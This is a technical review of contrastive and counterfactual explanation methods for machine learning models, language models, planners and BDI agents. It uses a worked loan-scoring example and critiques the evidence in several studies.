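Suppose a lender gives every loan application three scores, one for each possible decision, and chooses the decision with the highest score. If scores tie, the lender chooses the harsher decision. The scores depend on the applicant's debt in thousands of pounds, D, and her number of missed payments, M, both whole numbers. One applicant owes £2,000 and has missed one payment.

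| Decision | Score | Her score (D = 2, M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 2D + 3M | 7 |
| Send for review | 2D + M + 1 | 6 |
| Approve | 6 − D | 4 |

The lender rejects her. A simple feature attribution splits the winning score of 7 into 4 points from the debt and 3 from the missed payment, so it gives the debt as the main reason.

Now suppose she asks why the lender rejected her rather than sending her application for review. Subtracting the score for "review" from the score for "reject" gives 2M − 1. Debt does not appear in this difference because it adds the same amount to both scores, so the missed payment is the reason. If she asks why the lender rejected her rather than approving the loan, the difference is 3D + 3M − 6. Her debt contributes 6 points and the missed payment 3. Debt is again the main reason, since it raises the score for "reject" and lowers the score for "approve".

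Only these differences affect the decision. The lender could subtract 2D from all three scores without changing any applicant's decision. The score for "reject" would then be 3M, and the simple attribution would assign the whole score to the missed payment. Both contrastive answers would stay the same. An attribution for a single raw score therefore depends partly on how someone happened to write the formula.

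A counterfactual explanation describes a different application. Without the missed payment, the scores would be 4, 5 and 4, and the lender would send the application for review, which agrees with the contrastive answer. The applicant would get the loan if she had no debt, or if she owed £1,000 and had missed no payments. Each of these changes the two numbers by a total of 2, and no smaller change leads to approval. So there are two equally good counterfactuals for approval, even though the gap between "reject" and "approve" has only one breakdown, into 6 points and 3.

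*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) also distinguishes between asking why the model predicted the fact instead of the foil and asking how to change the input to favour the foil.

With only two classes, the distinction between contrastive and ordinary explanations mostly disappears. If the lender stops offering reviews, it can reject anyone for whom 3D + 3M − 6 is zero or more. This score is already the difference between the two options, so an ordinary attribution is also a contrastive one. Any change that prevents rejection also leads to approval, so a search for a different output cannot find the wrong foil. With three classes it can, because the smallest change that prevents this applicant's rejection is to remove the missed payment, which gets her a review instead of a loan. Even with two classes, there can be more than one counterfactual, because both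 routes to approval remain.

All these answers are about the lender's formula. It deducts 3 points for a missed payment whether or not people who miss payments are less likely to repay, and analyzing the formula cannot show whether they are.

### Isolating what separates two classes

Many neural networks make their final choice much as this lender does. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, h. The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in h by a weight and adding up the results. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* uses this structure to isolate the part of h that separates a fact from a foil.

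Let u be the fact's weights minus the foil's weights. The fact has a higher score than the foil exactly when u·h is positive, where u·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. Anything in h at right angles to u supports both classes equally, so the method removes it by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

For the lender, h is (2, 1, 1), where the last number multiplies the constant in each score. The weights are (2, 3, 0) for "reject" and (2, 1, 1) for "review", so u is (0, 2, −1) and the projection is (0, 0.4, −0.2). The debt entry is zero, as it was in the subtraction.

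In a network that reads text, the numbers in h have no such plain meaning, so the projection is not yet an explanation. To get one, the researchers remove something, such as a word from the input or information about gender from h, and measure the effect. If p stands for the model's probabilities before the removal and q for those afterwards, the measure is

δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)]

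Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities leaves out all other classes. If the lender's scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, removing the missed payment gives a δ of 0.46 against "review", while removing the debt gives zero. Against "approve", δ is 0.45 for the missed payment and 0.91 for the debt. The projection does not affect δ because it leaves u·h unchanged.

One experiment used a network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Such networks tend to answer "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap strongly affected the choice of "follows" rather than "neutral" (δ = 0.433) but barely affected the choice of "follows" rather than "contradicts" (δ = 0.006), so the overlap explains only the first contrast.

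The researchers also studied a network that predicts which of 27 professions a person has from a short biography. When they removed information about gender from h, the largest effect by far was on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney", with a δ of 0.804. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys are men. Hiding names and pronouns in the text instead gave a much smaller δ of about 0.1, but "attorney" was still the foil for which it mattered most. Both results are good evidence that the network uses gender to separate two similar professions.

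The method removes only information that a linear procedure can find, and it tests only the last layer. Even if removing a concept makes no difference, an earlier layer may still have used it.

### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat counterfactual explanation as an optimisation problem. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the examples, whereas their method keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. Given an input x and a target output y′, it looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

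λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, so the first term penalises missing the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered input and the original. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

The explanation depends largely on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between people's values and the middle value, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features.

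In the lender's case, this could break the tie between the two routes to approval. If the deviation is 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments, clearing the debt has a distance of 2/2 = 1, and the other route has a distance of 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5. If the deviations are swapped, the distances are 2 and 1.5, and the applicant gets the other explanation. The explanation can therefore change with the group of people used for comparison, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The formula also fails if more than half of that group have missed the same number of payments, because it then divides by a deviation of zero.

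Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. With ordinary squared distance, some answers included impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4, because grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores and so even these changes counted as small. With the weighted distance, the answers changed the exam scores and left the grade averages alone. For the two Black students in the example, the answers also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

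Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck. Different starting points may lead to different counterfactuals, and they suggest giving people several of them. This seems better than using a distance formula to choose one of the lender's two routes, although it makes the explanation longer.

The same kind of search also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, with changes that people barely notice but that alter the classifier's label. An adversarial example meets the formal definition of a nearby counterfactual but is useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones, and concluded that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

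They also make clear that their explanations describe what a model "believes". If someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn, he would not have trusted her had she been born under another sign, but her star sign has nothing to do with whether she deserves trust.

The same caution applies to their network for predicting diabetes. In one explanation, a patient would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. This doesn't mean that using a drug to bring her insulin to that level would change her risk. The search treats the features as independent, but changing one thing in a real body usually changes others.

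### Adding and removing features

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, search separately for pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that is enough on its own to produce the same label. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that are missing from the input and would change the label if added.

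The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia. If she has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the absence of sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ to the input x (not the δ of the previous method) that minimises

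c · max(s₁ − s₂, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

In the first term, s₁ is the score of the original label for the altered input, and s₂ is the highest score of any other label. This term falls until s₂ exceeds s₁ by the margin κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features.

The last term uses an autoencoder, AE, a network trained to compress inputs and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the altered input is unrealistic. This addresses the problem that Wachter and colleagues had with images. The constants c, β and γ determine how much each term counts.

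For a pertinent positive, δ must be part of the original input. The program checks that δ alone gets the original label, so the first term is reversed.

In one example, a network identifies a handwritten digit as a 3. The pertinent positive is a set of pixels that look like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line missing from the top, which would turn the digit into a 5. A method that highlights only the ink on the page cannot show the pertinent negative.

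The user does not choose the 5, however; the program uses whichever other label requires the smallest change. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested it on a company's invoices, which a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the program explained why the risk was not high, because changing the label to high required a smaller change than changing it to low. This would not have helped a user who wanted to know why the risk was not low.

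Allowing only additions can also leave a question without an answer. Adding more debt or more missed payments would never get the lender's applicant approved, so her rejection has no pertinent negative.

The researchers asked experts to judge the explanations of 45 invoices. The experts accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives, 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives and 86.6 per cent of the features that LIME picked out. The gap between LIME and the pertinent positives is fewer than two invoices, so it is weak evidence that the new method is better. More importantly, experts who accept an explanation are judging that it would be a good reason for the rating, which does not show that it was the network's reason. The researchers tested this separately by feeding the altered inputs back into the network, and the label changed or stayed the same as intended every time. This confirms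 that the search worked, but it does not show that the explanations are useful.

Their third test used brain scans of autistic and non-autistic people. The explanations pointed to brain networks that earlier research had linked to autism, and the paper suggests that they could help reduce diagnostic errors. But the two groups were nearly equal in size, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the classifier was right only about 61 per cent of the time. With a classifier this weak, we could learn little about autism even from a perfect account of how it works.

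### Reading the difference off a decision tree

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which carries a label. van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, use small trees to explain other models, in roughly these steps:

1. Take the model's output as the fact. Take the foil from the user's question, or use the second most likely class.
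2. Collect or generate other inputs and record the model's output for each.
3. Train a tree on them to tell the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the one in question.
4. Find the leaf that the input in question reaches, and the closest leaf labelled with the foil, counting the tests between them.
5. Remove the conditions that the two paths share, and report what is left of the path to the foil.

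Suppose the lender's applicant asks why she did not get a review. A tree that reproduces the lender's decisions needs only two tests. Anyone who has missed a payment gets no review, and anyone else gets one if she owes at least £2,000. The applicant has missed a payment. The steps give the explanation that a review requires no missed payments and a debt of at least £2,000.

The second condition is odd because she already meets it. It separates "review" from "approve" and has nothing to do with why the lender rejected her. It appears in the explanation because the tree compares the foil with every other class, not just the fact. A tree trained only on rejected and reviewed applications would need a single test, for missed payments. Lavelle and colleagues pointed out that any contrast can be reversed, but with this design the reversed question requires a different tree, which may use different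 features.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method with four kinds of model on each of three standard data sets, which had between 4 and 13 features. The explanations were short, with 1.33 conditions on average. The trees matched the models' outputs with an average score of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers had not yet tested whether people found the explanations satisfactory.

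The paper's example from the iris data set appears to swap two species. It gives a petal width of at most 0.8 cm as a requirement for *versicolor*, but in that data set *setosa* is the species with petals that narrow.

This kind of explanation describes the tree. It describes the original model only where the tree agrees with it, so Mittelstadt and colleagues' warning about simplified models also applies.

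REASONX, a tool by State and colleagues, also works with decision trees but gives the user more control. It turns each path through a tree into a set of inequalities. The user names the class she wants to compare with and can add other conditions. The tool then combines these with the inequalities and returns the inputs that satisfy them all, or the nearest such input.

This offers another way to choose between the lender's two routes to approval. The lender approves an application whenever D + M is at most 1. If the applicant says she cannot undo her missed payment, she adds the condition M = 1, and the only remaining answer is D = 0. The choice is then based on what she knows about her situation, whereas a distance formula would have made it arbitrarily.

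REASONX can also compare two models, for example before and after an update. In one of State and colleagues' examples, the first model gives label 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 5 and label 0 otherwise. The input has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, and the user keeps x₁ fixed, so x₂ must be at least 3 to get label 1. The second model has a threshold of 6, so raising x₂ to 3 is no longer enough, and getting label 1 from both models requires x₂ to be at least 4.

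When the tree approximates a more complex model, REASONX estimates how reliable each answer is. It picks 10,000 random inputs that fit the answer and reports how often the original model gives them the expected label. This check is useful because it applies to the individual explanation rather than the whole tree, and foil trees lack it. However, REASONX doesn't account for correlations between features when it picks the inputs, so the estimate may be inaccurate for inputs that occur in practice.

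### When the foil is any other class

Researchers who use formal logic can prove that their explanations are correct for the model, but they usually work with a weaker kind of contrast. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) relates two kinds of set. A sufficient set is a minimal set of feature values that guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output, which is the logicians' contrastive explanation from the first section.

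Take a model that outputs "yes" if A is true or if B and C are both true, and an input for which all three are true. The sufficient sets are {A} and {B, C}. Getting a "no" requires making A false and either B or C false, so the contrastive sets are {A, B} and {A, C}.

Each contrastive set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set, because the output cannot change while all the features in a sufficient set keep their values. Ignatiev and colleagues prove this, and also that the minimal sets that share a feature with every set on one list are exactly the sets on the other. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other.

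As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, a feature therefore appears in some sufficient set if and only if it appears in some contrastive set. So a full list of contrastive explanations in this sense adds no information to the ordinary explanations. The philosophy would lead one to expect this, because the foil here is "not P", and adding "rather than not P" to a question does not change what is being asked.

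The result changes when the user names a foil. For the lender's applicant, the contrastive sets are {debt} and {missed payments}, since changing either one can prevent rejection. The only sufficient set contains both. If the foil is "approve", {debt} is still a contrastive set, because clearing the debt is enough for approval, but {missed payments} is not. Keeping her debt at £2,000 guarantees that she is not approved, but it does not guarantee rejection, since she might get a review. When the foil is named, the contrastive sets are therefore connected to the sets of features that rule out the foil rather than to those that guarantee the fact.

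Ignatiev and colleagues call these "targeted" explanations and note that their theorem does not cover them, though their algorithms can still find them. The program first lets every feature vary while requiring the output to be the foil. It then tries restoring the features to their actual values one at a time, keeping each one fixed if the foil is still possible. For the applicant, with "approve" as the foil, it can restore the missed payment but not the debt, so the explanation is the debt.

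*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) also says that requiring a specific target class is a simple change. The field has nevertheless kept the weaker definition. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (October 2026) still defined a contrastive explanation as an answer to why the model did not assign any other class.

Unlike counterfactuals, these sets name the features to change but not their new values. They also don't account for the size of the change. They omit the route to approval with a debt of £1,000 and no missed payments, because it changes two features when changing one would be enough.

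Ignatiev and colleagues tested their approach on six data sets, using models built from many small decision trees. On five of them, the program found every explanation of a decision in under three seconds on average. On the sixth, it took about 17 seconds. Contrastive sets were usually more numerous but smaller than sufficient sets, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features. The researchers suggest that people may therefore prefer contrastive sets, but they did not ask people which they preferred.

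Another experiment used a classifier trained to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many contrastive sets consisted of a single pixel at the edge of the picture. The generator often left a few grey pixels there, and the classifier relied on them. These explanations were correct and useful, but they described a flaw in the generated pictures rather than anything about how people write digits.

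### Comparing groups of cases

Most of these methods explain one output at a time by considering hypothetical inputs. *CXAD* (Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi, 2025) instead compares two groups of actual cases. It explains anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual cases, often so that someone can investigate them. The method looks for contrasts between the cases the detector flagged and those it treated as normal. In Miller's terms, this resembles a question about a surrogate, because both outcomes occurred.

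Contrastive explanation suits anomaly detection well, because an anomaly is by definition different from the normal cases. Explaining the whole group can also show what the detector counts as abnormal, which explaining one flagged person may not.

Davidson and colleagues define three versions of the problem. For two of them, they give exact algorithms whose running time grows manageably with the size of the data. The third version involves finding several explanations at once, for data that contain many types of anomaly. They prove that this version is computationally intractable and use a general-purpose optimisation technique for it.

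They tested the method on pictures of celebrities, on hate speech and on COMPAS, a data set widely used in fairness research, because the correct explanations were clear or already well known. This is a sensible way to check a new method, but it doesn't show how well it works when nobody knows the answer in advance. The explanations also concern only what the detector treats as unusual. A person can be unusual without having done anything wrong, so whoever investigates a flagged case still needs evidence from outside the model.

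## How are language models, plans and software agents explained by contrast?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. A planning program has even more options because it assembles whole sequences of actions. With so many alternatives, "Why this output?" is hard to answer usefully unless the person asking names a foil.

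### One word rather than another

Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig illustrate the problem in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary feature attribution usually gives the most weight to the last word, "from". That word matters because it has to be followed by a verb ending in "-ing", but it supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. A contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when the question is why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

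Yin and Neubig get these answers by adapting three existing attribution methods to explain the difference between two scores. The simplest method deletes one input word at a time. If deleting "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" by 5 points each, "from" contributes 5 − 5 = 0 to the contrast. If deleting "dog" lowers the score of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 1, "dog" contributes 3 − 1 = 2. The other two methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the score difference is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. They are usually faster, because deletion requires running the model again for every word.

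Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences in which only one version is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which ending is correct, so a good explanation should highlight it. Across 12 kinds of sentence pair, the contrastive methods generally picked out the deciding word better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random highlighting. The improvement tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the end. These results are good evidence for the contrastive methods if the model relies on the same words as a grammarian would. If it sometimes chooses the right ending for another reason, an explanation that correctly reports that reason will score worse.

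In a further test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Without an explanation, they were right 61.4 per cent of the time. With one of the gradient methods, ordinary explanations raised this to 64.0 per cent and contrastive explanations to 65.6 per cent. With deletion, the figures were 63.1 and 64.6 per cent. Adding a foil therefore improved accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. The explanations were of the same predictions the students had to guess, so the study doesn't show that they could predict what the model would do with other sentences.

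One explanation may cover many foils, even when the vocabulary is large. Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 foils each and found that similar foils often had similar explanations. For example, when the fact was "he", the foils "she", "her" and "herself" formed a group. To choose the right gender, GPT-2 often relied on names and other gendered words earlier in the text. A person who wants to know why the model wrote "he" may therefore need to specify only the kind of foil.

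### Do score differences answer a contrastive question?

Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models also use the difference between two tokens' scores. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigate mistakes by newer models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, by building on Yin and Neubig's approach. They use the first wrong token in a response as the fact and a token that would have led toward a correct response as the foil.

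The score difference has a simple meaning. A model turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The total is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out of their ratio:

p(fact) / p(foil) = e^Δ, where Δ = score(fact) − score(foil)

If the model scores the fact 1 higher than the foil, the fact is about 2.7 times as probable, regardless of how the model scores every other token. For a score difference of Δ, the probability of the fact, given that the model picks one of the two, is 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). Hitchcock uses this conditional probability to analyse "Why P rather than Q?", so the score difference expresses a contrastive question precisely.

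Answering the question requires finding what in the input or the model produced the difference. Tan and colleagues trace the difference backwards through the network's layers, using rules that estimate how much each earlier value contributed. In one example, a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, writes a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The tracing shows that the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma but did not. The word clearly counted against it in a model with 4 billion parameters.

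Sometimes the layers reveal more than the input words do. In another example, the model should have started its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", a word from the instructions. "First" scored 5.25 higher than the brackets, which made it about 190 times as probable. At layer 16, the influence of the brackets in the prompt had overtaken that of "First", but later layers added enough support for "First" to reverse this.

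Tan and colleagues checked such tracings on 60 mistakes by hiding the input tokens that had contributed most. This stopped the model from producing the wrong token in every case, and required hiding only 1.7 tokens on average. That is good evidence that the tokens helped cause the mistakes. However, the test did not require the model to produce the foil instead, so it is better evidence about "Why P?" than about "Why P rather than Q?"

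Another technique, activation patching, comes closer to Lipton's Difference Condition. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts that lead to different outputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. This compares two actual histories, so it suits questions about surrogates. Tan and colleagues did not use it, because a suitable second prompt is hard to construct for a mistake that occurs in ordinary use.

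They often could not find a suitable foil. They found a usable pair of tokens for 41 per cent of the mistakes in mathematics, but for only 17 to 21 per cent in coding, following instructions and longer tasks with tools. In most of the failures at following instructions and using tools, they could find no single token that would have led the model back to a correct answer. Many errors remained unexplained even among the usable mathematical cases, perhaps because tracing a calculation requires more detail than their method provides.

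The choice among plausible foils also mattered less than one might expect from the crow example. When the researchers tried three other foils for each of 12 mistakes, about 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same on average. The sample is small, and the foils for each mistake were all alternatives to the same wrong token, but the overlap suggests that much of each explanation concerned what led the model to that token, whichever foil was used.

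### Editing the input until the output changes

Other methods search for an edit to the text that makes the model output the foil. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) does this for models that classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions. In its example, a model reads a letter to Ann and answers that she and her children will travel "by train". To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", the method changes the place where the writer will meet Ann from "the train station" to "your home on foot". The model then chooses "on foot".

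The method uses a second language model as an editor, which first learns to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. To explain a prediction, a program removes the words that most influenced that prediction, gives the editor the foil as the label, and has it fill the gaps. The program repeats this with different amounts of text removed until an edited version produces the foil.

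This worked for every film review in the tests, 99 per cent of newsgroup posts and at least 91 per cent of reading questions. The foil was always the model's second most probable answer, which may not be the one a person would ask about. The edits were also larger than "minimal" suggests, changing about 17 per cent of the words in film reviews and 33 per cent in reading passages. In Ann's letter, the editor also changed "town" to "house", which seems to have nothing to do with walking. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. A reader who sees a third of a passage rewritten may struggle to tell which change mattered.

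Short edits can reveal much more about a model. In one film review, changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was almost enough to turn the prediction from positive to negative, although the text still praised the film. Ross and colleagues found that, across 902 small edits, the editor replaced numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The model had apparently learned to rely on the rating and sometimes ignore the rest of the review.

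A foil is harder to specify when the output is a whole response, because nobody can list every other response the model might have given. *CELL your Model* (2024) searches for a small edit to the prompt that leads to a contrasting response, such as one that contradicts the original. Using a kind of response as the foil, rather than a particular one, makes the search practical, but by Gijsbers's argument a broad foil requires more from an explanation than a narrow one. A prompt that produces one contradictory response does not show why the model avoided all the others. The researchers tested the method on 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 documents to summarise, with a language model judging the results. They also measured the size of the edits and how often the edits had the intended effect. These tests don't show whether the edits help people understand the original responses.

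### Explanations that models write

A language model can also state a contrast in words. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who has peanuts and raisins and eats one of the two because she wants a sweeter snack. To work out which she ate, it helps to know that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet.

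Ten people first answered 100 such questions and explained their reasoning, without being told what kind of explanation to give. They explicitly contrasted the two options in 76 per cent of cases on one set of questions and 64 per cent on another. However, every question offered exactly two options and so supplied the contrast, as in the psychological experiments that Miller reviewed.

The researchers then wrote templates such as "P are ... while Q are ..." and had one language model fill in the blanks. They gave the completed sentences to a second model, GPT-2, before it chose an answer. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 62.6 per cent with no explanation to 73.4 per cent with the best contrastive explanations. An earlier method, which generated general questions about the topic and answered them, reached 69.5 per cent. On sentences like the one about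 raisins, accuracy rose from 54.8 to 60.3 per cent. The gains were smaller when the researchers trained GPT-2 further on the task.

To test whether the contrast was responsible, the researchers swapped the two options in each explanation, so that it would say that raisins are salty and peanuts are sweet. The paper's own example, however, only changes the order of the clauses, which leaves the meaning the same. Accuracy fell to 69.5 per cent on the physical questions and 57.6 per cent on the sentences, so the model did use the contrast to some extent. But both figures are well above those with no explanation, and at least half of the gain remained after the swap. Human judges also considered fewer than half of the contrastive explanations factually correct, even though the researchers had chosen examples in which the explanations led to the right answer.

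More recent studies ask a model to explain its own answer by rewriting the input. In one procedure from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), the model answers a question, lists the words or phrases that led to its answer, and then alters them as little as possible so that its answer would change. Giving the altered text back to the model shows whether its answer does change.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of requesting such edits from LLaMA and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 12 of 20 combinations of data set, model family and size, keeping the original answer in the conversation produced the most faithful edits, meaning those that most often changed the model's decision as intended. Asking for reasons first tended to produce smaller edits that agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence.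 For the largest LLaMA model, the agreement score on film reviews rose from 0.44 to 0.58. But these edits were not always the most faithful, so the edit that seems most sensible to a person may not be the best guide to what the model does.

### Comparing two plans

A planning program receives a description of the starting situation, the possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, explain a plan by making the planner produce an alternative:

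1. The user asks why the plan is one way rather than another.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint, such as "robot A must load this pallet".
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem.
5. The system shows the new plan beside the original and highlights the differences.

In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 units of time. Tom passes the second pallet on the way, so a user might ask why Tom does not load it. The system records whether Tom has loaded that pallet and adds a requirement to the goal that he has. The planner then finds a plan in which Tom carries the second pallet, but it takes 23.502 units.

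The rules of the warehouse cause the delay. A robot cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so in the new plan Tom goes to the destination to prepare the shelf, comes back for the pallet and makes the trip again with it. Two robots cannot be in the same place, so Jerry has to wait for Tom to leave. The system shows the changed actions and the extra time, but users have to work out these reasons for themselves. One participant in a later study wanted "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

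Comparing plans can show that the original is better without showing why the planner produced it, since the planner may never have evaluated the alternative. In tests with automatically generated questions, some added constraints led to better plans because they happened to steer the search away from unpromising options. In one case, the plan's duration fell by about 85 units from 256. The correct answer to "Why this plan rather than that one?" would then be that the planner had not found the better plan.

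The system can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user meant. If she asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner may have Tom prepare it but leave the rest of the plan unchanged, so that nobody uses the shelf. If the planner finds no plan in time, as happened for 86 of 840 restricted problems, she does not learn whether her suggestion is impossible or just hard to plan for.

Krarup and colleagues chose which questions to support by asking 15 people to watch animations of three plans and write down their questions. They collected 168 questions.

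| What the question was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Why the plan included an action, rather than leaving it out | 75 |
| Why it included one action rather than another | 35 |
| Why it left out an action, rather than including it | 17 |
| Why actions came at one time or in one order, rather than another | 24 |
| Other, including questions outside the scope of the method | 17 |

The study concludes that 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive. That figure depends on counting questions to which the researchers added "rather than not". Only 35 questions, about a fifth, named another action as the foil. For two of the three animations, the instructions also told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. The study shows that people who know the rules of a planning problem mostly want to know why the plan contains certain actions. It is weaker evidence that they usually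 have a particular alternative in mind.

Still, "rather than not" is more useful in questions about plans than in most other why-questions, because the starting situation and the goal stay fixed. The planner can search for the best plan that reaches the goal without the action, and use that specific plan as the foil.

In a second study, 20 people used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw highlighted differences and costs, while the other half saw the same pairs of plans without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. Both groups could compare the plans, so the result supports highlighting differences rather than contrastive explanation in general. The study measured how well people felt they understood the plan but did not test their understanding.

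### An agent that gets coffee

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a method that avoids Miller's criticism of Winikoff's earlier work because it looks for the difference between fact and foil. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent stores information about its situation as beliefs and its goals as desires, and chooses among plans that programmers have written for each goal.

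In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Another colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, but she has to be there. A shop sells good but expensive coffee. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts. Its goal was to get kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it ranked its own card above a colleague's, and it ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee. If the person asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the explanation is only that it had its own card and ranked that option higher. The method leaves out goals and conditions that the fact and the foil share. It also leaves out the reasons for earlier actions,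 on the assumption that the person asked about the first action that surprised them.

The contrast does not always shorten the explanation. If the foil is going to the shop, Winikoff's rules keep all six parts, including Ann's absence, which has no bearing on why the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. The rules keep every reason relevant to the choice among the three sources of coffee, even one about an option that is neither the fact nor the foil. Lewis's and Lipton's accounts would both exclude Ann's absence.

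The method also checks that a foil is valid. The agent must not have done it, and the fact and foil must lie on different branches of the same choice. Each must also be an action that could come first in its branch. Going to the shop is a valid foil for fetching a card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first. Barnes similarly requires the fact and foil to be possible outcomes of the same type of process, but this requirement is less precise. If the person names no foil, the method combines the explanations for all valid foils. In the coffee example, the combined explanation again includes all six parts.

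On 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, naming a foil usually made explanations much shorter. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, however long the full one became.

Winikoff then tested explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed responses from 104 people. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none in three situations for each machine, and later compared both kinds of explanation. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six situations, preferred the full one in another two, and had no clear preference in the other two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn,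 which may have been what people wanted to know.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than those who saw full ones. Median trust ratings were 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither group differed significantly in trust from people who saw no explanation. In two situations, people who saw full explanations were less confident than people who saw none that the machine had acted correctly. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. He describes the machines as trustworthy, so the study does not show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice an agent's mistakes.

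## How can a system tell which alternative a person has in mind, and does it matter?

Winikoff suspects that one of the pancake robot's contrastive explanations did badly because people had never expected its foil, tossing the pancake. Any system that explains by contrast can pick the wrong foil, because people usually just ask "Why?" and leave the listener to work out which alternative they have in mind.

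### How people guess the foil

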